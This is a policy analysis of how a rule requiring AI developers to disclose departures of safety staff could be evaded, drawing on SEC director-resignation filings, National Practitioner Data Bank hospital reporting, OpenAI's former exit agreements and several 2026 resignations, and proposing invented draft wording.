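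The SEC was less strict about terms that run out. If a board decides not to nominate a director for another term, the company does not have to file a Form 8-K, because the SEC does not count the decision as a removal. If the director hears of the decision and resigns, the company must file. Shareholders will see who is standing at the next annual meeting, but nobody outside an AI developer would see that a safety researcher's one-year contract had lapsed. A rule for safety staff should therefore cover contracts that the company lets expire.

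A company could hide the removal of particular safety staff more easily in a layoff, which explains many exits at once. Suppose the invented company lays off 100 of its 2,000 staff. If it chose them at random, about three would come from the 60 safety staff. If managers added three evaluators who had objected to a launch, the total would be about six. A random layoff would include six or more safety staff about one time in 13, so a regulator who saw only the totals would have little reason to ask questions.

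### How hospitals report doctors who resign

Negotiated exits are harder to define, because both sides may want to keep the departure quiet. A company may offer money for an agreed exit, and an employee who wants a good reference may gladly accept. Both can then truthfully call the decision mutual.

American hospitals have dealt with a similar problem since 1990, when the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) opened. The NPDB is a federal database of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions. Hospitals must check it when a doctor applies to work there and every two years afterwards, but members of the public cannot look up a named doctor. The law behind it, the U.S. Code's *Reporting of certain professional review actions taken by health care entities*, requires a hospital to file a report when it does either of the following:

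- restricts a doctor's clinical privileges (permission to treat patients there) for longer than 30 days, after a review of the doctor's competence or conduct
- accepts the surrender of those privileges while it is investigating the doctor for possible incompetence or improper conduct, or in return for not investigating

Congress included surrenders to stop hospitals and doctors from making private bargains. *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*, Levine and Wolfe's report for the consumer group Public Citizen, quotes a House committee's concern about "plea bargains" that served both parties but could endanger future patients. In such a bargain, the hospital avoids a dispute and the doctor leaves with a clean record, but the next hospital doesn't find out about the problem.

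Unlike the draft rule for AI developers, the surrender rule does not depend on why the person left. NPDB's *Q&A* confirms that a hospital must report a doctor's resignation during an investigation even if the doctor left because of a sick parent. Hospitals therefore cannot avoid reporting by writing "personal reasons" in the file. The test is whether an investigation was open, which is easier to establish than a motive.

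Hospitals could still argue about what an investigation is. NPDB's *Reporting Adverse Clinical Privileges Actions*, a chapter of its guidebook, defines the term broadly, as running from the start of an inquiry until the hospital makes a final decision or formally closes the matter. A routine review of every doctor does not count, but a targeted review of one doctor's competence or conduct does. The hospital's bylaws may help show whether an inquiry had begun, but NPDB is not bound by their definition of "investigation".

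NPDB applies the same approach to the other terms in the rule:

- **Suspensions:** A hospital must report a qualifying suspension whether it calls it "summary", "emergency" or "precautionary".
- **Length:** The 30 days are the days for which the restriction actually lasted, however the hospital worded it.
- **Partial exits:** A doctor who agrees not to use their privileges during an investigation has restricted them, and another entry in NPDB's *Q&A* treats this as a resignation.
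- **Leave:** In its December newsletter, NPDB (2024) explained that a leave of absence during an investigation counts as a surrender unless it leaves the doctor's privileges completely unaffected.

The August newsletter from NPDB (2024) applied the rule to a surgeon whose hospital suspended her after a patient complained. Two weeks later the hospital offered to let her return with restrictions, and she resigned instead. She argued that the offer showed the investigation was over. NPDB disagreed because the hospital had not taken a final action or formally closed the matter. Her resignation was therefore reportable, even though a two-week suspension alone would not have been.

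Hospitals and doctors also try to settle the question by contract. NPDB's *Use of Private Agreements* describes state licensing boards that declined to file reports because they had signed agreements not to. NPDB replied that such agreements don't affect whether an action must be reported. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals, has a regulation on this in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Prohibitions concerning negotiations* (2014), under which reporting "may not be the subject of negotiation in any settlement agreement". In 2023 the department proposed removing its separate NPDB regulations and relying on the health department's, but FindLaw still listed this one as current in January 2025.

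A court may enforce a settlement even if one of its promises cannot lawfully be kept. Frier Levitt's *Physician Awarded Settlement with Hospital Despite NPDB Reporting Stance*, a law firm's account, describes a doctor who accepted $300,000 on condition that the hospital retract its report. When the hospital did not retract it, the doctor tried to cancel the deal, but a West Virginia judge enforced the settlement because the hospital had no lawful basis for withdrawing the report.

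Parties can avoid a report by ordering events carefully, but not simply by promising not to report. *Hoedt v. Vanderbilt* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, concerned an orthopedic surgeon whose hospital suspended him in March 2022, the day after a patient died unexpectedly. In their settlement, the surgeon agreed to practice under supervision for a time, after which the hospital would close its investigation and restore his privileges. He would resign only after that. The agreement stated that the resignation "shall not be a reportable event".

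The hospital had already reported the suspension. The court upheld its reports but did not have to rule on the clause about the resignation. The clause may not have been necessary, since the surrender rule does not cover a doctor who resigns after an investigation has closed and not in return for avoiding one. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could avoid reporting a departure by closing the employee's safety complaint the day before signing an exit agreement.

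### How often hospitals report

These rules appear hard to avoid, yet hospitals have filed far fewer reports than predicted. Before the NPDB opened, the federal government predicted 5,000 hospital reports a year and the American Medical Association predicted 10,000. Levine and Wolfe found that hospitals filed an average of 650 a year from 1990 to 2007. By the end of 2007, 2,845 of the 5,823 registered hospitals, or 49 percent, had never reported a doctor.

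The most recent figure is not much better. After 33 years, federal officials said roughly 45 percent of hospitals had never reported, according to Gothamist's *She felt ‘like a human septic tank.’* (2023). The share was about 75 percent at the end of 1993, according to HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general. This fall does not show that hospitals became more willing to report, because a single report removes a hospital from the "never reported" group for good. The share therefore tends to fall over time even if hospitals' behavior doesn't change.

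Some hospitals did change their behavior to avoid reporting. Levine and Wolfe cite a federally funded study of 144 rural hospitals in the Pacific Northwest, in which 20 percent said that since the NPDB opened they had made more use of measures that did not require a report. The most common were monitoring doctors more closely (13 percent of hospitals) and requiring further training instead of restricting privileges (12 percent). Seven percent of hospitals had doctors resign or give up privileges voluntarily more often, and 5 percent kept disciplinary periods under 31 days more often.

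The five percent that admitted to the practice is only about seven of the 144 hospitals, though others may have been reluctant to admit to it. Extra training might be better for patients than a suspension, even if a hospital chose it partly to avoid a report, but a 29-day suspension followed by a return to unsupervised surgery is harder to defend.

Gothamist found similar tactics in the records of one doctor in Oklahoma. In 2004 a hospital suspended his privileges and opened an investigation, then told him there was nothing to report because it had resolved matters within 30 days. The next year the medical director of another hospital carried out what he called an "informal investigation" of the doctor's operations. The director then wrote to confirm that the doctor would no longer do one type of operation, a privilege "you have voluntarily denied yourself".

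Gothamist concluded that the second hospital did not have to report either step. Under NPDB's current guidebook, the words "informal" and "voluntarily" would not by themselves have determined whether it had to report. But a hospital that reports a surrender needs evidence, such as committee minutes, that it had already begun to investigate, and a hospital that keeps few records may have none. Robert Oshel, who worked at the NPDB for 15 years, told Gothamist that hospital staff also warn doctors to resign before an investigation starts, which he said "happens a lot".

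None of this shows how much of the shortfall comes from avoidance. The predictions may have been too high, and a small hospital may go for years without a reportable case. In *Are clinical privileges action reports to the NPDB linked with hospital characteristics?*, Singh, an NPDB researcher, found that the odds of reporting were about nine times as high for hospitals with at least 400 beds as for those with fewer than 100. One would expect roughly that difference if bigger hospitals simply had more doctors and therefore more cases.

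However, hospital size probably doesn't explain the whole gap. At the government's predicted rate, the average hospital would have filed about 15 reports by the end of 2007. Even a hospital with a tenth of the average number of cases would have had only about a 23 percent chance of filing none, if cases arose independently. The share of hospitals that had never reported also differed between neighboring states, at 48 percent in Massachusetts and 25 percent in Connecticut, so the difference isn't only between big cities and the countryside.

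According to a 1999 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which Levine and Wolfe quote, a lack of poor care was an unlikely explanation. The study suggested that hospitals were failing to identify problem doctors and were imposing penalties that did not require a report, though it acknowledged that its evidence could not establish the causes. Neglect may also play a part. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that five veterans' facilities had not begun deciding whether to report seven providers. Hospitals also had little reason to fear punishment for not reporting, since none had lost its legal protections over it by late 2008.

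An exit-disclosure duty could avoid some of this uncertainty. A regulator with a list of safety staff would know roughly how many departures to expect, whereas nobody knows how many doctors each hospital should report. If the invented company had to report every departure, it would file about nine notices a year, and the chance of a year with none would be about one in 8,000. A developer with only ten safety staff would expect 1.5 departures a year and would have none about 22 percent of the time, so a year without a notice would be little evidence that it had failed to report one. But the regulator could still compare successive staff lists and ask about anyone missing from the later one.

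### Doctors who did not know about the investigation

NPDB's broad reading can be hard on the people reported. A hospital must report a doctor who resigns during an investigation, even if the doctor did not know about it. This prevents a hospital from avoiding the report by keeping the investigation secret and suggesting a resignation. But a doctor might also take a better job elsewhere and later discover that the hospital had reported the move as a surrender under investigation.

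One surgeon took such a complaint to the Supreme Court. His lawyer, Thomashower (2023), wrote in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* that the hospital told the surgeon there was no investigation, then reported him for giving up his privileges during one, or to avoid one. According to the petition, New York's health department found that his care in the case met the accepted standard, but the report stayed in the NPDB for 14 years and destroyed his surgical career in the United States.

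These are one side's allegations. The lower courts ruled for the government, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Thomashower also cites a federal audit from 2000 that found inaccurate information in about a third of 79 reports on restricted privileges.

A doctor in this position has few ways to challenge the report. The health department checks whether the report is accurate and whether the hospital had to file it, but not whether the investigation was justified. Bloomberg Law's *US Physician Quality Clearinghouse Beats Adverse Report Claims* (2025) covers the case of a Maryland surgeon whose hospital reported that he had let his privileges expire while under investigation. The court held that the NPDB did not have to consider whether the hospital had followed its own bylaws.

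A notice that a safety researcher has left an AI developer would be much less damaging than a report that a surgeon may be incompetent. The difference would shrink if the duty applied only to people who left during an investigation. Suppose an evaluator leaves to spend more time with her children while the company is investigating a leak of test results. A notice that she left "during an open investigation" would give readers a reason to suspect her. If the company had to report every departure, readers could infer nothing about her conduct from the notice.

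A drafter might instead copy the hospital rule by requiring a notice whenever someone leaves while a safety concern they raised is still open. That would avoid arguments about motive, but it could discourage people from raising concerns, and the company could close a concern just before signing the exit agreement. If a drafter used such a rule anyway, it should cover concerns open at any time in the few months before the departure. The company should also have to tell the employee, before they decide to leave, that their departure will be reported.

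### OpenAI's exit agreements

Hospitals and doctors bargained over reports that already existed or might soon exist. AI developers have had no such reports to bargain over, but at least one has used exit agreements to control what departing staff could say.

*Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support organization AIWI, describes the contract that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign until 2024. The contract barred them from ever criticizing the company and from revealing that the contract existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, risked losing equity they had already earned. Agreements like this appear to have been in use since 2017.

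Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. News reports valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. On May 17 the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in *Vox*. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. The company also told former employees in a memo that it had never done so.

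OpenAI then promised to remove the criticism ban from its standard exit agreements and to release former employees from it, unless the ban applied to both sides. AIWI cites one estimate that more than 500 people may have signed agreements with the ban, and five have said publicly that OpenAI released them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company had been removing similar terms from its severance agreements since June 1 and would not enforce the old ones.

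The exception for mutual promises matters here because a negotiated exit is likely to involve them. A senior researcher with a lawyer might well ask the company to promise not to criticize her in return for her silence, and hers might be the departure outsiders most want to understand.

Most other changes since 2024 have come through company policy. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy prohibits retaliation and states that employees may report to government agencies, but AIWI questions whether its protections are legally binding. AIWI also cites an index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The index scores companies on whether they have made clear that exit terms cannot block safety whistleblowing. Anthropic scored ten out of ten, OpenAI and Google seven, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese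 developers zero.

Congress has not yet passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would make some restrictive agreements unenforceable. A researcher who merely thinks the company is moving too fast has no protection under SB 53 for saying so, and the company may offer the researcher money to leave quietly.

The OpenAI agreements restricted former employees, so if the company had been under an exit-disclosure duty in 2023, it would still have had to file. But an employee who had signed one could not have publicly contradicted a misleading notice without risking their equity. The agreements also seem to have stayed out of public view for about seven years, so a regulator could not assume it would hear about a term that limited filings.

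### Wording for negotiated exits

A drafter could deal with most of these tactics by replacing "resigns" with a broader departure event:

> A member of the safety staff departs on the earliest of these dates: when they first tell any manager that they have decided to leave, even if the developer has not accepted the decision; when the developer tells them, or agrees with them, that their work will end; and when their safety work ends or is materially reduced. It does not matter who proposed the change, what the parties call it, or whether the person keeps a title or salary. Leave does not count while the person has a right to return to the same work. The developer must file a notice within ten days, or before it next releases a new model if that is sooner. The notice must give the date of each of these events and list all other departures from the same team in the previous 12 months. Any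 term of an agreement that prevents, delays or limits a filing is void, but the rest of the agreement stands, and nobody has to repay money because the developer filed.

This wording is invented, like the earlier drafts. It covers resignations, dismissals, layoffs, expired contracts and exits by mutual agreement, so no one has to tell them apart. The evaluator in the table would count as departing on March 16, and the company would have to file by March 26. If she had become a "senior safety adviser" instead, she would count as departing when her testing work stopped.

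"Materially reduced" will cause arguments, as "regularly" would, but if the threshold were fixed, some companies would probably stay just below it, as some hospitals did with the 30-day rule. If a reduction counted only after 30 days, a company could bring the evaluator back for one day in every 30. The regulator could publish examples, as NPDB does, and keep the final decision. Losing access to test results would normally count, but a few weeks on another project would not.

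The sentence about leave protects people who are ill or caring for a new baby, since the company would not have to report them while they had a right to return to the same job. An employee on paid notice has no such right, so the company couldn't use paid notice to delay a filing. But a company could promise a right to return that neither side expected the employee to use. The regulator could check for this by asking about anyone who had been on leave for more than, say, six months.

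Listing earlier departures matters because a company can spread connected exits over time and describe each one differently. Suppose five members of an eight-person evaluation team leave within a year. One resigns, one accepts redundancy, one becomes an adviser, one moves to a product team and one reaches the end of a contract. Five separate notices might look like ordinary turnover among the 60 safety staff. But if 15 percent of safety staff normally leave each year, a given team of eight would lose five or more members by chance only about once in 350 years. With seven or eight such teams, this would happen to one of them about once in 50 years.

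The wording adds exits together by team and date because a test based on cause would be easy to avoid. If a company had to add together only departures that arose from "the same dispute", it could deny that there was a dispute. The company could still move people to different teams before they left, but each move would require a notice if it ended or materially reduced their safety work.

The paragraph on agreements follows the NPDB's approach but also lets the employee keep the settlement payment. Otherwise, a company might argue that an invalid term voided the whole settlement and ask for its money back. An employee who feared this would have a reason to help the company avoid a filing. With this protection, the company would have little reason to pay for silence toward the regulator, because it would have to file anyway.

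A company could still pay people to delay giving notice. If it offered every evaluator a bonus for staying until a week after the launch, an evaluator who had decided to quit might wait for the money before telling her manager, and the company would have nothing to report until she did. Banning bonuses for delaying notice would catch the most obvious offers. But companies also pay retention bonuses to keep experienced testers through a busy period, when their work is most useful, and the same contract could serve both purposes.

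## Why the person left: rules that depend on a disagreement

Under the wording for negotiated exits, a company would have to report every departure of safety staff, whatever the reason. The simple draft rule is much narrower and applies only when someone leaves "because of a disagreement over safety".

Someone who prefers a reason-based trigger could make the following argument:

- A person who leaves over safety may know about a danger that the company has not disclosed.
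- Most people who leave safety teams do so for other reasons.
- Reporting those other departures would waste readers' time and intrude on people's privacy.
- When someone does leave over safety, the company will know and will report it.

Most people would agree that departures over safety can be informative and that most departures have other causes. Reporting the invented company's seven other departures a year would have drawbacks, but a regulator can easily read nine short notices and keep the names confidential. If companies reported honestly, the larger benefit of asking about reasons would be that every notice concerned a safety dispute.

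The weak point of these rules is that they assume honest reporting. A notice is correct only if the person tells the company the real reason, whoever hears it passes it on, and the company accepts that the rule applies. Listed companies have long had to report when directors leave over a disagreement, and their filings give some idea of how often such a rule works.

### Four disagreements in 3,825 resignations

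In *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, Eckstein and Granov collected 54,404 Form 8-K filings from 2016 to 2024 by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Of these, 10,090 fell under Item 5.02, which covers resignations as well as matters such as appointments and pay. They identified 3,825 resignations by directors and senior executives. Companies attributed four of these resignations, about 0.1 percent, to a disagreement.

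That percentage does not measure how often companies conceal disputes, because the total includes executives, whose disagreements a company does not have to report, and nobody knows how many of the directors left over a dispute. The percentage would probably still be small without the executives. Even if only a quarter of the 3,825 were directors, the four disclosures would amount to 0.4 percent of them. The sample may also underrepresent disputes, because it includes only companies that were still in the index when Eckstein and Granov did their research and so leaves out any that collapsed after a boardroom fight.

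The few disagreements that companies disclosed were often already public, so investors learned little even from those filings. Companies also described a new director's background at some length, but often gave a departure only a sentence or two.

Eckstein and Granov also found that 293 of the 500 companies, or 58.6 percent, used three or more phrases for departures, such as "resign", "retire" and "not stand for re-election". They think companies probably vary the wording to soften the news. The variety is weaker evidence of that than it seems, because the average company in the sample had between seven and eight departures, and some of those people will really have retired or declined another term.

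Two cases illustrate what a filing can omit. Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, left the board of its parent company Meta in 2022, and the company's filing cited no disagreement. According to later news reports, he had objected at a board meeting before he left to Meta's spending on its virtual worlds project, the metaverse. Dave Morton resigned as Tesla's chief accounting officer in 2018 after less than a month and cited no concerns about the company's leadership or financial reporting. According to later reports, he felt that Elon Musk and other executives had ignored warnings about the plan to take Tesla private.

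Eckstein and Granov treat both as disagreements that should have been disclosed, but the rule didn't require Tesla to report Morton's, because he was not a director. Thiel's case is less clear, because he evidently disagreed with company policy but could have left for another reason. Meta had to report the disagreement only if it caused him to leave, and an outsider who knows about the disagreement still can't prove that it did.

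### Why directors keep quiet

The person leaving may hide the real reason, so the company does not always have to. In *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth*, Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues examined the reasons given for resigning by independent directors, who sit on a company's board but have no job there. They argue that these directors have a financial interest in hiding their real reasons, because directors often own shares in the company, do business with people there and hope for seats on other boards.

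Their results fit that account. Directors were more likely to resign when the company was about to do badly, or when they had more of a reputation to lose. When a director gave no reason, or one that was vague or impossible to verify, the company tended to perform poorly both before and after the resignation. According to Eckstein and Granov, the study covered 2004 to 2012, and about 1.6 percent of the resignations came with a disclosed disagreement. At that rate, the 3,825 resignations in Eckstein and Granov's own study would have included about 61 disagreements instead of four. The gap doesn't show that companies became more secretive, because one study covered independent directors and the other included executives.

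Eckstein and Granov give other reasons why directors stay silent. Directors become friends with colleagues whom a public protest would embarrass. Shares and options made up around 63 percent of directors' pay in 2023, so a protest that lowered the share price would cost them money. Two Delaware court decisions from 2013 also left directors worried that resigning from a troubled company could make them personally liable for failing in their duties.

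Safety researchers seldom face that legal risk, but the other reasons apply to them at least as strongly. Many own shares in their employer that may be worth far more than a director's annual fee. They also tend to like their colleagues, and only a few other companies do similar work.

Investors seem to draw some conclusions even when a company doesn't clearly explain a resignation. Bar-Hava and colleagues found that share prices fell and analysts cut their forecasts after resignations with vague or missing reasons. The reaction was milder when the company had just reported good results or when investors had more information about it. A notice without a reason can therefore still be useful to people who can compare it with other information, as investors can with a listed company's accounts and share price. A regulator would need similar material about an AI developer, such as the dates of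 model releases and the results of safety tests.

### Hewlett-Packard and Tom Perkins

In 2006 a Hewlett-Packard (HP) director resigned during an argument in front of most of the board, but the company decided that it had no disagreement to report. *In the Matter of Hewlett-Packard Company* (2007) gives the SEC's findings, which HP neither admitted nor denied when it settled.

HP had been investigating leaks to the press from its own board. Thomas Perkins, a venture capitalist who chaired the board's nominating and governance committee, believed that he and the chair of the board had agreed to deal with the leaker privately. But on May 18, 2006, the full board heard the findings, including the name of the director responsible. Perkins objected repeatedly during about 90 minutes of discussion. He considered the offense minor and thought a quiet warning would have been enough. When the board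 voted to ask the director to resign, Perkins resigned and walked out.

HP reported Perkins's resignation four days later without mentioning a disagreement. It had concluded, on advice from its general counsel and outside lawyers, that he disagreed only with the chair, and not with the company over its operations, policies or practices. This conclusion had some basis, because according to the minutes he had objected specifically to the chair's decision to take the matter to the full board. But the SEC found that he had also resigned over the board's vote, and that both disputes concerned the company's governance and its policies on sensitive information. HP should therefore have described them.

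An AI developer could make HP's argument more easily, since researchers usually argue with a manager. Suppose an evaluator quits because the head of testing refused to allow another week of tests. The company could call this a scheduling disagreement between two colleagues. A reason-based rule would need to cover disagreements with anyone acting for the company, including a direct manager.

By concluding that there was no disagreement, HP also deprived Perkins of the formal means of contradicting that conclusion. Item 5.02 gives a director the right to see the company's description of a disagreement and to file a reply, but only if there is a disagreement to describe.

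Item 5.02 handles mixed motives better than the draft rule. It covers a disagreement that caused the resignation "in whole or in part", so a company can't avoid describing one merely because the director also wanted more free time. But the company has to describe only what it believes caused the resignation, and only if an executive officer knows about the disagreement. This gives a company that would rather not file a reason not to ask why a director is leaving. At a large AI developer, a researcher's complaint might never reach an executive officer, so a rule for safety staff should apply if any manager knows about the disagreement.

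HP disclosed more on September 6, about three and a half months after its first filing, once Perkins and SEC staff had begun to question that filing. The SEC ordered HP not to break the rule again, and the order included no fine. Few cases could be easier to classify, because there were minutes and many witnesses, and Perkins was willing to challenge the company. A junior evaluator who loses an argument in a private meeting would have none of these advantages.

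### Resignations from AI developers in 2026

Several people who left AI developers in 2026 publicly explained why. Their statements allow the phrase "disagreement over safety" to be tested on real departures, although the companies had no duty to report any of them.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI looks like the simplest case. He led transparency work on the safety team, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). On October 3 he published an essay in *The Atlantic* titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that Robinson had worked there for three and a half years. He helped draft the preparedness framework, which is the company's policy for managing severe risks from its models, and oversaw the safety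 reports for 12 major launches.

Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. He wanted safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. A company determined to avoid a filing could still argue that he criticized its culture and pace, not any particular safety decision. In response to the essay, OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. A lawyer could use that to argue that both sides agreed about safety and differed only over how to achieve it.

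The company could also point to the friendlier parts of Robinson's essay. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his description of his former colleagues as people who "work hard, and try to make good choices". None of these arguments is very convincing. The SEC's phrase "operations, policies or practices", which the draft rule lacks, would defeat most of them, because releasing first and fixing later is clearly a practice.

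Timing could cause a more serious problem. Suppose a researcher tells her manager only that it is time for a change, then publishes her real reasons two months later. The company could truthfully say that it knew of no disagreement during the ten days it had to file, and the draft rule would not require it to report the disagreement after learning of it.

After resigning, Robinson hired a public relations firm to help with the attention, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese summary of the essay. Most people who leave will not go to that much trouble to be heard.

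Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic is harder to classify. He led the company's Safeguards Research team, so any sensible definition of safety staff would have covered him. On February 9 he posted a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not give a specific reason for leaving, though he wrote that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions.

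Anthropic could honestly have concluded that Sharma thought the company had failed to live up to its values, that he was worried about the world in general, or that he had a private reason the letter did not mention. Under the draft rule, it would have had to choose one of these explanations. If it filed nothing, outsiders might have missed a warning, but if it reported a disagreement over safety, it would have attributed to Sharma a dispute he had chosen not to describe.

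Sharma published his letter, but someone who wants no publicity might avoid a filing by giving the company a harmless reason for leaving. The company would usually be glad to accept that reason, so neither party that knows about the disagreement would have an interest in reporting it.

The meaning of "safety" is just as uncertain. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI in the same week as Sharma's letter because of the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. In a *New York Times* essay quoted by Tech Brew (2026), Hitzig argued that users had confided in the chatbot to an unprecedented degree and that advertising would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules. ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* presented this as a safety resignation, but her objection has little to do with catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. A company could reasonably define "safety" to include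 or exclude such a departure, and would probably choose the definition that required fewer filings.

Caitlin Kalinowski worked on robotics and hardware at OpenAI, so a rule for safety staff would not have covered her, but her reasons for leaving show how hard it can be to decide whether a disagreement is about safety. She resigned in March on "principle" over how the company had handled a partnership with the Defense Department, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Some people would call the military use of AI a safety issue, and others would call it politics. Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI* quotes her as having "deep respect" for chief executive Sam Altman and the team. A company that judged departures by the tone of the farewell message could easily have missed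 that she was leaving in protest.

Sometimes the company and the departing staff give conflicting reasons. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had fired three researchers for a "breach of trust", while they accused the company of putting its corporate interests above safety. Even if the draft rule covered dismissals, OpenAI could have relied on its own explanation and filed nothing. A rule that applied regardless of the reason for leaving would have required it to report all three departures.

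A drafter could improve the wording by covering anyone who left partly because of a disagreement about the developer's models, tests, safeguards or release decisions. That would clearly cover Robinson and might cover Hitzig. It would not settle Sharma's case, because better wording wouldn't help a company find out what somebody was thinking.

### The two triggers compared

Nobody knows what share of departures over safety an AI developer would report under a rule that depends on why the person left. The table shows what happens at the invented company if it reports all of them or one in ten. In the bad year, six people leave over safety instead of the usual two.

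| Trigger and conduct | Average notices in a usual year | Average notices in a bad year | Chance of no notice in a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-based, company reports every safety departure | 2 | 6 | 0.2 percent |
| Reason-based, company reports one in ten | 0.2 | 0.6 | 55 percent |
| Reason-neutral, company reports every departure | 9 | 13 | Almost zero |

Notices based on why a person left would give by far the clearest warning if the company reported honestly. But if it reported only one safety departure in ten, outsiders would more likely than not receive no notices in the bad year.

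We can estimate how honest a company has to be for a reason-based trigger to work better than a reason-neutral one. When departures happen independently, the yearly count typically varies by about the square root of its average. Dividing the rise in notices by that square root roughly measures how clearly the rise stands out. The result is 4/√9, or about 1.3, for the reason-neutral trigger and 4/√2, or about 2.8, for a reason-based trigger with full reporting.

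If the company reports only a share *r* of its safety departures, the average in a usual year is 2*r* and the rise is 4*r*, so the measure becomes 4*r*/√(2*r*). This equals 4/√9 when *r* is 2/9, or about 22 percent, so the reason-based trigger gives the clearer warning if the company reports more than that share of its safety departures. The break-even point equals the share of all departures that are over safety. The rarer safety departures are, the smaller the share of them the company has to report for the reason-based trigger to give the clearer warning.

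This is a stronger case for asking about reasons than the directors' record might suggest. However, the calculation assumes that the company reports the same share of safety departures every year, and it has the most to hide in a bad year. If it reported 40 percent of the two safety departures in a usual year but only 13 percent of the six in a bad year, it would average about 0.8 notices in both. Outsiders would see no change, although three times as many people had left over safety.

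Comparisons between companies would be even less reliable. A developer that honestly reported two departures over safety disagreements would look worse than a rival of the same size that had six but reported them only one time in ten. Other companies would notice that honest reporting had hurt the first developer. With a reason-neutral trigger, the honest developer would average nine notices and the rival 13, so the rival would usually look worse, as it should.

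A regulator could also check reason-neutral filings much more easily by comparing them with the staff list. Under a reason-based trigger, it would have to interview the person who left, and rely on a frank answer, to check whether the company was right not to report the departure.

### Letting only the leaver state a disagreement

A drafter doesn't have to give up on reasons altogether. The company knows when someone left, while the person leaving knows why, so the rule could ask each of them only for what they know best. It might add this to the earlier wording:

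> The developer must report every departure from its safety staff, whatever the reason. Within 12 months of leaving, the person may tell the regulator in confidence that a disagreement about the safety of the developer's models, tests, safeguards or releases contributed to their departure. Only they may make this statement. The developer may not ask whether they have made it, or offer anything in return for their silence.

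Under this invented wording, the company no longer decides whether a disagreement counts. The disagreement need only have "contributed to" the departure, so a researcher who left partly for better pay could still make a statement. Someone like Sharma could explain more to the regulator than to the public, or say nothing. The 12 months would help people who want to wait until they have sold their shares or found another job, and those who need time to work out why they left.

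Many people would probably still stay silent, as directors do. Suppose half of those who left the invented company over safety made a statement. The regulator would receive nine notices and one statement in a usual year, and 13 notices and three statements in a bad one. There would be about a 5 percent chance of receiving no statements in a bad year. The regulator would still have to be careful with the other departures, because in a usual year one of the eight people who made no statement would also have left over safety. The chance for each of them would be 12.5 percent, down from 22 percent.

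The regulator should not ask people to declare that they had no disagreement. If the form had a box for that, companies would ask for a ticked copy as a condition of severance pay, and most people would tick it. An optional statement gives companies less to ask for, because someone who makes no statement has not denied a disagreement.

Confidentiality makes it harder to buy silence, just as a secret ballot makes it harder to buy votes. A company could still break the rule by paying someone not to make a statement, but it couldn't find out whether the person had stayed silent. Confidentiality would also discourage threats by employees. A researcher disputing a bonus might threaten to allege a safety disagreement unless the company paid, but the company would have little reason to pay for a promise it couldn't check.

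Some statements would still be mistaken or malicious. Eckstein and Granov point out that companies can sue for defamation when directors resign in protest in bad faith. The threat of a lawsuit from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would deter many honest researchers too, so it seems better to protect statements made to the regulator in good faith. The regulator could limit the harm from false statements by treating a statement as a reason to ask for documents, without assuming it was correct.

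If statements were confidential, the public would also learn less than it would from a notice with a published reason. Anyone who wanted to speak openly still could, as Robinson did. The regulator could publish totals for everyone else, but not yearly totals for a single company. If it announced that none of the nine people who left the invented company had reported a disagreement, the company would know that everyone it had paid to stay silent had done so. Totals that combined several developers would avoid this, but they would not show which company people were leaving over safety.

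## Who describes the departure: the company's account and the leaver's reply

Under the wording in the previous section, only the person who left can tell the regulator that a disagreement over safety contributed to the departure. The company can still give its own account, in the notice or to the press. It can usually speak first because it chooses when to file and has lawyers and a press office, while the person leaving may be looking for work or waiting for severance pay.

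A company uses pre-emptive characterization when it describes a departure before the leaver does, in a way that makes a later complaint seem less believable or less interesting. It might say that the leaver performed poorly or leaked information, which makes them look unreliable. Or it might describe a reorganization or a friendly parting, which suggests there is nothing to ask about. A reporting duty could make this more common, because a company that has to file a notice about every exit has a reason to prepare an account of each one.

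### False accounts, selective accounts and files of criticism

Suppose an evaluator at the invented company objects to a launch in January, misses two deadlines in the spring and loses her job in June. A report that she resigned to spend time with her family would be false, and the dismissal letter would prove it. The company could truthfully report that it dismissed her after she missed two deadlines, but this would still be misleading if her colleagues missed as many and kept their jobs.

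A penalty for false statements might deter the family story, but it would not affect the one about deadlines. The main argument for giving the evaluator a right of reply is that she may be the only person who knows the missing facts and has a reason to share them.

A company can also start building its case long before anyone leaves. Suppose each of the 60 safety staff misses about two deadlines a year, and managers normally let it pass. If the evaluator's manager starts recording her missed deadlines after she objects, within a year the company will have about two entries on her and none on anyone else. She can't rebut the entries, because they are true. A regulator would have to check when the entries began and how the company treated other staff who missed deadlines.

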